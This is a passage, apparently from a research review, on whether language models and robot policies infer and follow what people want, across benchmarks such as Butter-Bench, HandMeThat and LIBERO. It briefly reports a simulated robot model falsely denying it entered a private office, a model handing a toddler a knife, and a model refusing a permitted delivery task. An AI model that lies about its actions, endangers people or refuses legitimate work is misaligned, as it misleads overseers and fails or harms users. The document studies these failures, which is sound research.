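| Judging whether the main goal has been achieved | 92.2% | 86.2% | 71.8% | 99.4% |
| Naming the objects in view | 51.5% | 63.5% | 33.7% | 75.8% |
| Overlap between the model's box and the object's true box | 24.3% | 60.8% | 26.7% | 81.7% |
| Choosing the next action and its object | 71.5% | 85.8% | 4.4% | 98.2% |

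To test the first skill, which they call "goal recognition", Bang and colleagues give the model a goal and ask whether the steps so far have achieved it, yes or no. Despite the skill's name, GPT-5's 92.2% therefore doesn't measure how often it inferred what people wanted. The score also isn't comparable with the 24.3%, which measures the area two boxes share as a fraction of the total area they cover. A model can score low on that measure even when it picks the right object, because it may draw the box poorly.

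The results show that GPT-5 often failed to list correctly what was in front of it, and that a much smaller model could learn to do better without a physical body. Some of what the small model learned was specific to ALFRED, though. In a different simulator, it drew much better boxes around objects than before its training but was slightly worse at naming them.

Bang and colleagues also left out parts of the training to see which mattered. Success on whole tasks fell most, by 9.3 percentage points, when they removed the examples about predicting and recognizing the effects of actions. Those examples used before-and-after images to teach the model something close to what SayCan's value function supplied.

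### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a real robot. The company Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. The model chose simple actions such as driving, taking a photo, checking a map, sending a message or waiting. Because the models had no fingers to control, clumsiness couldn't explain much of their failure.

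Six models attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks, operating the robot through a web page with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
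| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, at 40%, while people averaged 95%. The people used the same robot body and camera view as the models, so neither can explain the difference. But the people had a lifetime of moving around buildings and handing things to each other, and the experiment can't show whether that experience was necessary or whether the models could have learned the same things another way.

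Two of the tasks depend on the user's intent. In one, the user says "someone gave you butter. Can you bring it to me?" but has moved away from the desk marked on the map. The user wants the butter wherever they are now, so the robot should look for them or ask where they are. No model did this in five attempts. Sharrock and colleagues think the models failed to pick up on social cues, but a model might also have missed the empty chair in the camera image. Telling the robot in a message that the chair was empty would help separate these explanations. If it then asked where the user was, it had probably understood the request but hadn't noticed that the user was gone.

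In the other, the user asks the robot to deliver the butter and go back to charge. Grok 4 announced the delivery and headed for the dock six seconds later, before anybody could have taken the butter off the tray. This resembles the car wash error, because common sense should be enough to realize that the user has to take the butter before the robot leaves. But only 67% of the human attempts succeeded, and the paper elsewhere gives 50% for tasks that need confirmation, so the instructions or the messaging system may have partly caused the failure.

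Some failures had little to do with understanding the request. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that the butter was in a paper grocery bag, but it then turned to get a better look, lost track of where it was and gave up, which counted as a failure to identify the bag. Gemini 2.5 Pro once responded to "pass the butter" with lines from a cartoon about a butter-passing robot, apparently taking the request as a joke.

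The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that it had wheels, and then it began avoiding stairs. A sentence of text gave the model a fact about its body that it hadn't learned from having one. This is only a partial solution, since nobody can list every such fact in advance. The robot also still went over an edge while approaching some stairs to photograph them, because it controlled its movements poorly. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, underestimated what the robot could do. It refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on its tray.

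Extra training for robots didn't help either. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained to reason about physical settings, scored 27%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may derive from a smaller Gemini model, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. It also failed three of its five full deliveries by asking too many questions. KnowNo's threshold is meant to prevent this by limiting questions to when more than one option remains plausible.

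### Models that steer the robot themselves

SayCan needed separate software to turn "pick up the sponge" into movements, and that turned out to be the harder problem (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). From 2023, researchers trained vision-language-action policies, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do much of this without special robot training by specifying where the gripper should go, but it pauses for seconds at a time to work out each move.

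Astra no longer seems to need a menu of skills. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It scored 34.6 out of 100 when it chose from named operations, as in SayCan, and 38.0 when it chose target positions itself. Information about the layout of the scene helped more. Adding depth images, the robot's own readings, code for calculating positions and more decisions per attempt raised the score to 50.3. But each task came with a description of what counted as success, so the model had little intent to infer.

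Scores have risen quickly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on the same benchmark after studying demonstrations, with up to ten times the usual number of steps. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers by November, although most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. The low scores of the 2025 models are therefore poor evidence about what robots can do now.

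They don't remove the problem of unstated requirements. In a prototype test from the group that reported the 81.9% result, people state a need in ordinary language, and Astra still lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. People who ask for something from the fridge rarely add that the door should be closed afterward. Astra may well be able to infer that requirement but fail to keep track of the open door.

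*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compares written situations with robot control more directly. The researchers tested five recent Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios, both in text and while controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in a home.

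The models behaved well in text, so it's unlikely that they simply lacked the relevant common sense. Poor perception plausibly explains many of the failures, but controlling a robot also requires the model to navigate and keep track of a longer task. Perception can't explain everything, since Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations despite knowing or suspecting that it had. A third condition, in which the model still controls the robot but also gets an accurate written description of the room, would help show how many failures came from poor perception. HandMeThat, a benchmark of household requests, describes the scene in text, so the model doesn't need to see anything.

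## HandMeThat: ambiguous household requests with the scene written out

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a benchmark set in a simulated household with more than 200 movable objects. A simulated person does part of a chore, stops, and asks a robot for something in words that usually fit several objects. The robot gets a written list of everything in the house, including where each object is and whether it's dusty, open or frozen, along with a record of what the person has done so far. Because the text describes the whole situation, poor perception can't explain a wrong answer.

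### Finding the dusty one

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one episode in full. A person goes to a cabinet, opens it and takes out a document. She carries it to the sofa, opens a box there and puts the document inside. Then she says, "Please give me the dusty one."

Her words could refer to any of more than 30 dusty, movable things in the house, including two pans, a hat and a Christmas tree. But she seems to be boxing up documents, and only two documents are still outside the box. Only one of them is dusty, so that must be the one she wants. If she had put a bow in the box instead, the same words would probably have meant the dusty bow on the sofa, so the two versions would make a good paired test.

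A real person probably wouldn't make this request. The dusty document is on the sofa where she is already standing, so she could pick it up herself. A hearer who expected her to be sensible might look for something farther away. Some objects are also in odd places, with saws on the countertop and shampoo in the pool. The chores come from tasks that people described, but a program places the objects, plans the person's movements and words her request.

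### Four levels of ambiguity

HandMeThat sorts episodes by what a listener needs in order to find the right object. Let W be the set of objects the person would accept, U the objects that fit her words, and G the objects that would help with her goal. R contains the objects a listener would still consider after also taking into account why she chose those words.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
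| 1 | W = U (the words are enough) | "Give me the dusty document" |
| 2 | W = the objects in both U and G | "Give me the dusty one," from someone boxing up documents |
| 3 | W = R | "Could you pass that from the sofa?" |
| 4 | W is only part of R | A request for fruit that doesn't specify the kind |

In the level 3 example, a book and a coat are on the sofa, and the person could use either. The room has other books but no other coat. "From the sofa" helps single out one book but would be unnecessary for the only coat, so she probably means the book.

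Later studies mostly use a second version of the benchmark, which has 116,146 episodes and 25 kinds of chore. In this version, people found the right object 100% of the time at level 1, 80% at level 2, 40% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. They did equally well when they had to look around the house instead of getting a full description. In the first version, though, having to look around lowered success at level 2 from 80% to 52%. Those figures come from only 25 episodes each.

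People's low scores at the higher levels are partly due to how the program words requests. It favors words that would lead a listener to the right object, but each descriptive detail has a cost. In simplified notation:

P(words | object) ∝ exp(2 × [log P(listener picks the object | words) − number of details])

For the simulated speaker, an extra detail is worth including only if it makes the listener at least 2.7 times as likely to pick the right object. If two objects are equally plausible, a detail that identifies the right one only doubles that probability, so the speaker will usually leave it out. A real person might well think the extra word was worth the effort.

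The formula also assumes that the listener already knows the speaker's goal, which the robot doesn't. In the HandMeThat paper, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this made some level 3 episodes impossible to solve. For the second version, they changed where the person stops, so that her earlier actions give a better clue to what she needs next. That made a simple rule very effective. A program that looked for the same kind of object the person had just handled succeeded 64% of the time at level 2, and its 39% and 29% at levels 3 and 4 nearly matched people's scores. (It received each request in logical form, so it didn't have to interpret any English.)

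### Inferring the goal before planning

FISER, the method in Wan and colleagues' 2024 study, separates working out what the person wants from deciding how to get it. A language model using FISER first writes down which object the person is probably asking for, then lists the robot's actions. The researchers tried FISER with GPT-4 Turbo and with a small model of about 5 million parameters trained on episodes from the benchmark.

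| Success rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct prompting | 72% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a list of chores and a solved example | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the list, the example and FISER | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| Small trained model | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| Small trained model with FISER | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |

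At level 2, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded more than twice as often with FISER as with direct prompting. Nearly half of that gain came from the list of possible chores and the solved example, which gave the model extra information. FISER itself added 11 percentage points at level 2 and nothing at level 1, where the words already identify the object. We would expect this difference if FISER helps the model infer the goal.

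The small model did better than people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned the simulated speaker's habits and not because it understands people better than they do. Its roughly 100,000 training episodes could have taught it which objects she tends to ask for and how she words her requests. The result at level 2 is more informative, because people do well there too. At that level, a model with no body, which had never seen a picture, came close to human performance after enough practice with written episodes.

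In about a fifth of 100 level 2 episodes, GPT-4 Turbo planned poorly, for example by going to the wrong place for an object. Sometimes it brought something the person had already put where it belonged. It also made sensible guesses that the benchmark counted as wrong, such as bringing a radish to someone who was making soup. Radishes do go in some soups, but the program that generated the episodes didn't include that goal. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks knowledge of the simulator rather than common sense.

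When the researchers removed the irrelevant objects from the description, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose to just under 85%. They took this as a sign that the model had trouble picking out what mattered in a long description. That may be true, but they used the person's actual goal to decide which objects were irrelevant, so removing them also gave away much of the answer.

### Combining words and actions

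CLIPS, an inverse-planning program from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, explicitly combines evidence from a person's actions and words. For each possible goal, it plans how the person and the assistant would share the work, then scores that plan by how well it explains both.

CLIPS inferred goals less accurately when the researchers gave it only the words or only the actions. In the game where a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, it assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74 with both kinds of evidence, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. Guessing among the gems would give 0.25, and people averaged 0.67. In a simulated household, CLIPS averaged 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone.

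CLIPS also went beyond the literal request when the goal required it. In one scene, a player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem she is heading for, and the assistant brings both. But CLIPS has to consider every possible goal in turn, which is manageable with four gems or a dozen household tasks. The first version of HandMeThat has more than 300,000 possible goals.

Language models don't need such a list. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested three of them on 20 scenarios from the gem game. Its system, Tomcat, gives a model the layout in text, along with the player's movements and instruction. GPT-4o identified the player's goal in 85% of the scenarios and the text-only DeepSeek-R1 in 80%, while 52 students averaged 80.4%.

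With roughly the same information as the students, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. They often interpreted requests too narrowly. For instance, when a player asked for help with a red door, they ignored the blue door that also stood between her and the gem she wanted. The models matched people only after seeing seven worked examples of the reasoning and some extra rules, including a reminder to infer which gem the player wants.

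The examples may have taught the models to infer what a person needs next, or may have taught them only that people in this game often need more keys than they ask for. Testing the same prompt in a different setting would help show which. DeepSeek-R1's improvement also amounts to only four scenarios, which could be due to chance.

### Pictures made from the text

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used a method called CEMIR to test whether a picture can make a long description easier to use, even if it adds no new facts. For each of the person's actions, one model writes a short description of the scene and another turns that description into a picture. The model that interprets the request gets the short description, the picture and the original text, but not FISER's instructions to reason about the person's intent first.

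The researchers compared FISER and CEMIR on 400 episodes, 100 at each level, and ran each episode three times. They tested four models, from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, to GPT-5. The table shows how often each model found the right object, with FISER's score first and CEMIR's second.

| FISER / CEMIR | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% / 83% | 18% / 18% | 8% / 7% | 7% / 8% |
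| GPT-5-mini | 77% / 77% | 15% / 16% | 8% / 5% | 8% / 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63% / 58% | 7% / 8% | 4% / 6% | 4% / 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 22% / 20% | 6% / 10% | 4% / 4% | 4% / 4% |

None of the 16 differences was statistically significant. The choice of model and the kind of ambiguity affected success much more. GPT-5 succeeded about four times as often as Qwen at level 1, but its success rate fell by more than 60 percentage points at level 2, where it had to infer the goal.

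This result covers only pictures generated from the text, so it doesn't show whether seeing a real scene helps with inferring intent. The pictures could show only what the text already stated or what the picture-making model had invented. Two people who checked a sample of the generated material found errors in about 6% of the steps. A camera in a real kitchen can pick up things that nobody wrote down, such as which way a person is looking, but real perception remains untested on this benchmark.

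The comparison is inconclusive even as a test of illustrations, because CEMIR adds pictures and stories but leaves out FISER's reasoning instructions. A benefit from the pictures could have offset a loss from the missing instructions. A fairer test would give the same model FISER's instructions with and without the pictures. The scores at levels 3 and 4 are also so low that we can learn little from them about either method.

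GPT-5's scores are puzzling. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, got 36% at level 2 with FISER in the earlier study, twice GPT-5's 18% in the newer one. The newer study used different solved examples and spread its episodes evenly across the 25 kinds of chore, which may have made them harder. Whatever the reason, 18% is probably a poor guide to how well GPT-5 would understand requests from a real person, let alone how well today's stronger models would.

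### When only the person's preferences would help

At level 4, even perfect reasoning about the scene and the goal leaves more than one possible answer. Suppose someone packing a picnic needs one more piece of fruit, and the refrigerator contains apples, bananas and strawberries. Any of them would complete the picnic, but only the one the simulated person has in mind counts as correct. If all three are equally likely, the best helper will be right a third of the time, which is close to people's score of 30%.

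The robot needs to know what this particular person likes, and neither a body nor a better view of the fruit would help with that. It could learn her preferences from her past choices, much as the small FISER model seems to have learned the simulated speaker's habits. When the researchers had that model identify the person's overall chore as an extra step, its success at level 4 rose from 43% to 51%.

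The robot could also ask for clarification, as in KnowNo. HandMeThat's software allows clarifying questions, but the researchers turned this off because the models they tested couldn't use it. Because the robot is scored on a single guess, wrong answers at level 4 look like failures to understand the request. But a robot that brings a banana to someone who would have preferred an apple has still understood that she needs fruit for a picnic. Asking "which one?" would often be better than guessing.

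### Acting on what others know

The person in HandMeThat never has to tell the robot where anything is, because both have access to the whole scene. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent some private information. Language models control two or more agents, usually three, in a simulated 3D house, and each agent can enter only certain rooms and send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach that cabinet. The agents get their shared goal in writing, so the benchmark tests whether they can use theory of mind to work together, not whether they can infer what someone wants.

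Half of the 300 tasks are standard and half are hard. The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it when every agent had all the private information. Trouble with moving around or handling objects is therefore unlikely to explain most failures.

On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, and their success rates on single attempts ranged from 3% to 8%. Yet they averaged 45% on direct questions about what the other agents knew, and Gemini-Pro scored 63%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what others know without being able to act on it. They attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room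 the partner couldn't enter.

These failures are real, but the scores of zero exaggerate them. The program that wrote the hard tasks drew mainly on examples that leading models had already failed. Requiring three successes in a row is also very strict. A model that succeeds 8% of the time would do that less than once in a thousand tries. And completing a long task with partners takes much more than answering a question about one of them, so even a model that used its knowledge well would probably score lower on the task. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Gemini-Flash, for example, completed the task in 42.5% of attempts but scored only 27.5% on the questions about what others knew.

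## Robot policies that keep doing the familiar task when the instruction changes

When told to "pick up the milk" with the milk in plain view, several leading robot policies will usually pick up the ketchup instead if they were trained to pick up ketchup from that table. They do this even though the instruction leaves almost nothing to infer. Unlike text-only models, these policies have cameras, a real or simulated arm, and training on recordings of robots at work, so they are a good test of whether a body and robot experience are enough for following instructions.

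### From pictures and words to movements

A typical vision-language-action policy, or VLA, starts out as a vision-language model. Researchers then add an "action expert", a network that turns what the model has computed from the camera images and the instruction into movements. In π0.5, a widely studied policy from the company Physical Intelligence, the action expert begins with random numbers that stand for the next short stretch of movement. It then improves them in about ten small steps:

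new movement = current movement + step size × v

Here v is the expert's prediction of how the numbers should change, given the images and the instruction. The robot carries out the finished movement, takes new images and repeats the process.

The policy learns by imitation. Training adjusts it until it produces the movements in a set of recorded demonstrations when it gets the same images and instructions. As Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, point out, a demonstration contains a long series of images and movements but usually only one instruction, so the policy sees far more variety in pictures than in words. They describe a policy with a formula that resembles inverse planning:

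P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | image, action)

The first factor is how likely each action is in a scene like this one, regardless of the instruction. The second is how well the instruction fits each action. Suppose every demonstration at one particular table comes with a request for ketchup. The image alone then determines the instruction, so the second factor is the same for every action and has no effect. A policy can imitate all of these demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction.

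A world-action model learns to predict future camera images as well as actions. LingBot-VA predicts both together, while FastWAM predicts video only during training, not when it controls a robot. Such a model should learn how its movements will change the scene, the kind of knowledge LeCun thinks language models lack. But if every recording of a table shows an arm picking up the ketchup, a model can predict the rest of the video, as well as the actions, without using the instruction.

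### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested two VLAs and two world-action models in LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tabletop tasks. In each of ten scenes with six objects, they changed only the object named in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The policies had already learned to pick up each of these objects in some scene, so neither the objects nor their names were new.

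They also tested the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes. The table shows how often each policy went for each object and how often it completed the task it was given.

| | Went for the original object | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA), simulation | 86.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (VLA), simulation | 96.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM (world-action model), simulation | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
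| LingBot-VA (world-action model), simulation | 96.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

All four policies succeeded at least 98% of the time in the simulated scenes with the original instructions, so clumsiness can't explain their failures when the instructions changed. A policy that chose one of the six objects at random would go for the requested one about 17% of the time, more often than any of the four did.

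The world-action models did no better than the VLAs, so learning to predict future images isn't enough to make a policy follow instructions, at least when its training scenes are this repetitive. LeCun's claim that an intelligent system needs a world model could still be true.

### Where the instruction gets lost

To test whether the new instruction reaches the network in a usable form, Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools for reading a fact off a network's internal activity. In both VLAs, the probes identified the object named in the current instruction almost perfectly, although the policies mostly went for a different one. The researchers didn't run this test on the world-action models.

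The probes are a weak test because they read the activity at the instruction's words, and the instructions differed only in the object's name. Success therefore shows that the activity still encoded the name, but not that the policy had connected the name with the right carton. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the part of π0.5 that processes the object's name kept drawing on the image of the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues also found that robot training had made the network's activity depend more on the scene and less on the requested object. They caution that none of this establishes what caused the wrong choice.

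An experiment in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the cause. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. In 200 attempts, π0.5 usually reached for the place where the requested object had been during training. By a strict count, it reached the object itself 29 times.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. It can influence how the network processes the image, which helps the policy find the named object, and the action expert also receives it directly. When the researchers blocked the image route, the policy never reached the moved object. When they blocked the direct route, it reached the object 64 times. So the image route led the arm toward where the object was now, and the direct route toward where it used to be. In the original scenes both routes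 lead to the same place, and π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked.

π0.5 behaved differently in the two studies when asked for a different object in an unchanged scene. Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly went for the original object. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which used only five combinations of scene and request, it mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training. The choice of scenes or differences between versions of the policy might explain the different results. In both studies, the policy rarely went to the requested object's actual location.

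Robot training can even weaken the connection between words and visible things. π0.5 and two related policies, π0 and π0-FAST, were all built from the same vision-language model. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, that model's attention (a measure of which parts of the input the network draws on) followed the object to its new position. After robot training, π0.5's attention still followed the object, but the other two policies' attention did not. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a network uses, but π0 also never reached for the moved object when either route was blocked. If grounding means being able to link "milk" to the milk in view, these two policies seem to have lost some of it in learning to control a robot.

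### When the policy gets no instruction at all

A policy should be able to do a task without an instruction if the scene makes the task clear. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* with several VLAs on two groups of LIBERO tasks. In the "object" group, the scene is a good clue to the task. In the "goal" group, ten tasks share the same scene, so a policy needs the instruction to identify which one to do.

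| Tasks completed | Object group, correct instruction | Object group, no instruction | Goal group, correct instruction | Goal group, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction in the object group, but all four policies needed one in the goal group. This shows that VLAs can learn to use words when the words are useful in training.

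However, a drop in success doesn't prove that a policy understood the missing words. With an empty prompt, SmolVLA, a small policy, fell from 89% to 0% success in the object group, where the scene should have been enough. The empty prompt may have been too unfamiliar for it. And when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy may be treating a familiar sentence as a label for a familiar movement, without understanding the words.

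Policies also carry on when an instruction makes no sense. Hou, Wu and Chang (*ConflictVLA-Bench*, 2026) gave eight VLAs instructions that contradicted themselves, mentioned objects that weren't there, or asked for something physically impossible. Every policy completed the original task less often than before, by at least 17 percentage points. Even when the policies failed, they often approached the original object and started along much the same path, which suggests that many of these failures weren't sensible refusals. Telling the policies to check whether the instruction made sense didn't reliably help, and it made some worse at ordinary tasks.

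### How people ask for things

The instructions in these tests are far more explicit than the ones people give each other. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 students videos of a robot doing 15 household tasks. The students wrote what they would say to get another person to do each task, producing 750 instructions.

Xu and Wu broke each task into single manipulations, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and each manipulation into an action, an object and a destination. They then measured what share of these details were explicit in an instruction. The share fell from 0.89 for tasks with one manipulation to 0.27 for tasks with three or more, because people switched to phrases like "all the yellow objects", which the listener has to work out by looking. Average instruction length rose only from 9 words to 16, and few people listed every step of a long task.

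The students wrote to a person by design, because people may speak more literally to a robot. Owners of household robots might therefore spell out more than the students did, at least until they tired of doing so.

In the second half of the study, the researchers gave three robot policies instructions for 120 simulated tasks. A language model wrote the instructions so the researchers could control what each one left out. Twenty other people tried to tell its instructions from human ones and were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the results for π0.5, the most successful of the three policies. All of these instructions treat each manipulation separately.

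| What the instruction states | Success |
|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| The same, but the listener has to identify objects and destinations from the scene | 35.2% |
| The result, with objects and destinations named | 33.5% |
| The actions, without objects or destinations | 26.9% |
| The intent, with about a third of the details named | 22.8% |
| The intent, with none of the details | 18.8% |

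The policy did only slightly worse when it had to look around for the right object, but it lost at least 40% of its successes when the instruction gave only the intent, as in "I want the objects sorted by color". Success also fell when the instruction combined steps, as people do when tasks get longer. On tasks with several manipulations, it dropped from 23.5% with every step listed to 15.9% when the instruction grouped objects together, and to 13.1% when it described them as a set.

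The other two policies, π0-FAST and the world-action model Cosmos3-Edge, showed the same pattern. Cosmos3-Edge's performance dropped the least when it had to identify objects from the scene, which Xu and Wu attribute to its vision-language model rather than its ability to predict video.

Xu and Wu changed only the wording of the instructions and kept the task in each scene the same, so a policy could succeed without working out the description if the scene suggested the task. This may explain why scene-dependent descriptions reduced performance only slightly, even though some policies ignore which object an instruction names. The policies they tested had trained on a different collection of robot data, so they couldn't just repeat a memorized scene, but a lone banana beside a bowl is still a strong hint. Running the same tasks with an empty prompt would show how much the scene contributed.

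The low scores for intent also call for caution. In one of Xu and Wu's examples, "I want to clear the table" is supposed to mean putting the banana in the bowl. A person might reasonably put it somewhere else, and the simulator would count that as a failure. People controlling the same robot wouldn't score 100% on such requests either, and their score would be a fairer standard than performance on the fully specified instruction.

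### Corrections and rewordings

People also tell a helper *how* to do a task, as in "grasp the carrot by the green end". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by five VLAs on simulated tasks, had a language model write a correction for each, and reran the attempts with the corrections. The three general-purpose policies succeeded in 12.8% of cases with the corrections and 11.8% when the advice was reversed, so the content of the advice made almost no difference. They succeeded in 28.2% of cases when they tried again without a correction, though this comparison is a little unfair because only these retries used new random numbers. The two policies designed to follow instructions better also did best when they tried again without a correction.

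Different descriptions of the same goal can produce different behavior too. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) asked three world-action models to move a mustard bottle "so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box". In other runs, they worded the goal as "so that the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". The models succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts with the first wording and 2 of 24 with the second. Across all the goals tested, reversing the description in this way lowered success by an average of 12 percentage points, though it helped for a few goals.

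At least some of the trouble here may come from misunderstanding the sentence. Abbas and colleagues separately tested the language model that FLUX 3 Action, one of the three policies, uses to read instructions. It interpreted all ten straightforward descriptions correctly but only four of the ten turned-around ones, and in all six errors it swapped the two sides of the relation. The language model in another policy, Cosmos3 Nano, interpreted all 20 correctly from the text alone, yet the robot's success still depended on the wording.

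The scoring can miss whether the robot did what a person intended. In one run, the robot was supposed to put a cube behind a bowl but moved the bowl in front of the cube instead. The simulator counted this as a success because the cube was now behind the bowl, even though the person might have wanted the bowl left where it was.

### Why the familiar task wins

Researchers have offered three main explanations: the instructions in the training data are too narrow, the scene alone is enough to identify the task, or the architecture (how the parts of the network connect) is flawed.

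Park and colleagues have direct evidence for the first. They added about 270,000 instructions to existing demonstrations, describing how the robot moves at each stage, and left the movements themselves unchanged. Policies trained on these instructions moved in the direction a correction called for in about 84% of cases. Policies trained identically but with the original instructions did so in about 53%, close to chance. But the policies learned only the kind of instruction they had practiced. Most of the new instructions described directions of movement, and the policies still grasped the requested end of a carrot no more often than chance.

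The difference between LIBERO's object and goal tasks supports the second explanation. Jiang and colleagues also found this difference when they replaced instructions with random sentences, using templates that allow requests such as "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano." All four policies still completed between 49% and 87% of the object tasks, but only 4% to 12% of the goal tasks. The policies hardly needed the instruction for the object tasks because the scene indicated what to do, but they did need it for the goal tasks.

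In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) make the case for an architectural fault. They studied VLA-Adapter, a policy that succeeds 98% of the time with the sentences it trained on but only 47% of the time with paraphrases. Its internal activity still mostly indicated the right task. In one test, they gave the policy a paraphrase but replaced the language information entering the last block of its action network with what the familiar sentence would have produced. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They concluded that the policy interprets the paraphrase correctly but makes errors when converting it into movement.

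That is convincing evidence of where the failure occurs, but narrow training data could still be the cause. The action network had learned from only ten sentences, one per task, so nothing in its training taught it which differences in wording to ignore. π0.5, which trained on much more varied data, already scored 74% on the paraphrases. Likewise, the direct route misleads π0.5 because of what it learned from repetitive demonstrations.

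The first two explanations also overlap. In most of this data, a policy that follows the scene does as well as one that follows the words, so training doesn't favor the words. Architecture then affects how easily the network learns to ignore the instruction and how easily researchers can correct that. On present evidence, the data seems to be the bigger problem, but nobody has run what would be the best comparison, which is to train the same policy on both narrow and truly varied instructions while also changing how the words reach the action expert.

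### What a body and robot training can't guarantee

In the target replacement study, the requested object was in view and within reach of a real robot, but both policies usually went for something else. So a body and training on robot data are not sufficient for obeying an explicit instruction, let alone for inferring an unstated one. Situational access isn't sufficient either, because the cameras showed everything the policies needed. Missing common sense is unlikely to explain the failure, since understanding "pick up the milk" requires hardly any.

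But the study can't show that a body is unnecessary. A policy's failure for lack of varied instructions isn't evidence of whether a policy without a body, or without any past bodily experience, could succeed.

Someone who thinks bodily experience is essential could object that these policies had the wrong kind. They copied recorded movements and never got to try things and see what happened, much like the infants who only watched someone else use the sticky mittens. That's fair, but it makes the requirement more specific. A body would help only if the learner used it in situations where the words mattered, such as when people ask for different things from the same table.

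General models that can steer a robot, such as GPT-6 Astra, might make this error less often because they have no memorized demonstrations of the scene to repeat, but none of these studies tested them.

### Making the instruction count

Xu and colleagues' method, APT, splits training into two stages. The action expert first trains on images and movements, without instructions, to learn the range of things a robot might do. The researchers then add instructions to select among those possibilities. The table compares APT with π0.5 and with LangForce, a method that pushes a policy to rely more on language. It shows averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

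| Success rate | Objects moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object named | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce got better at responding to new instructions but worse at handling new arrangements of objects. APT improved at both but still failed almost three times out of four. Xu and colleagues also tested CaP-X, in which a language model writes a program for the robot to run. It succeeded 14% to 18% of the time when the instruction named a different object, so having a language model write the program doesn't fully solve the problem either.

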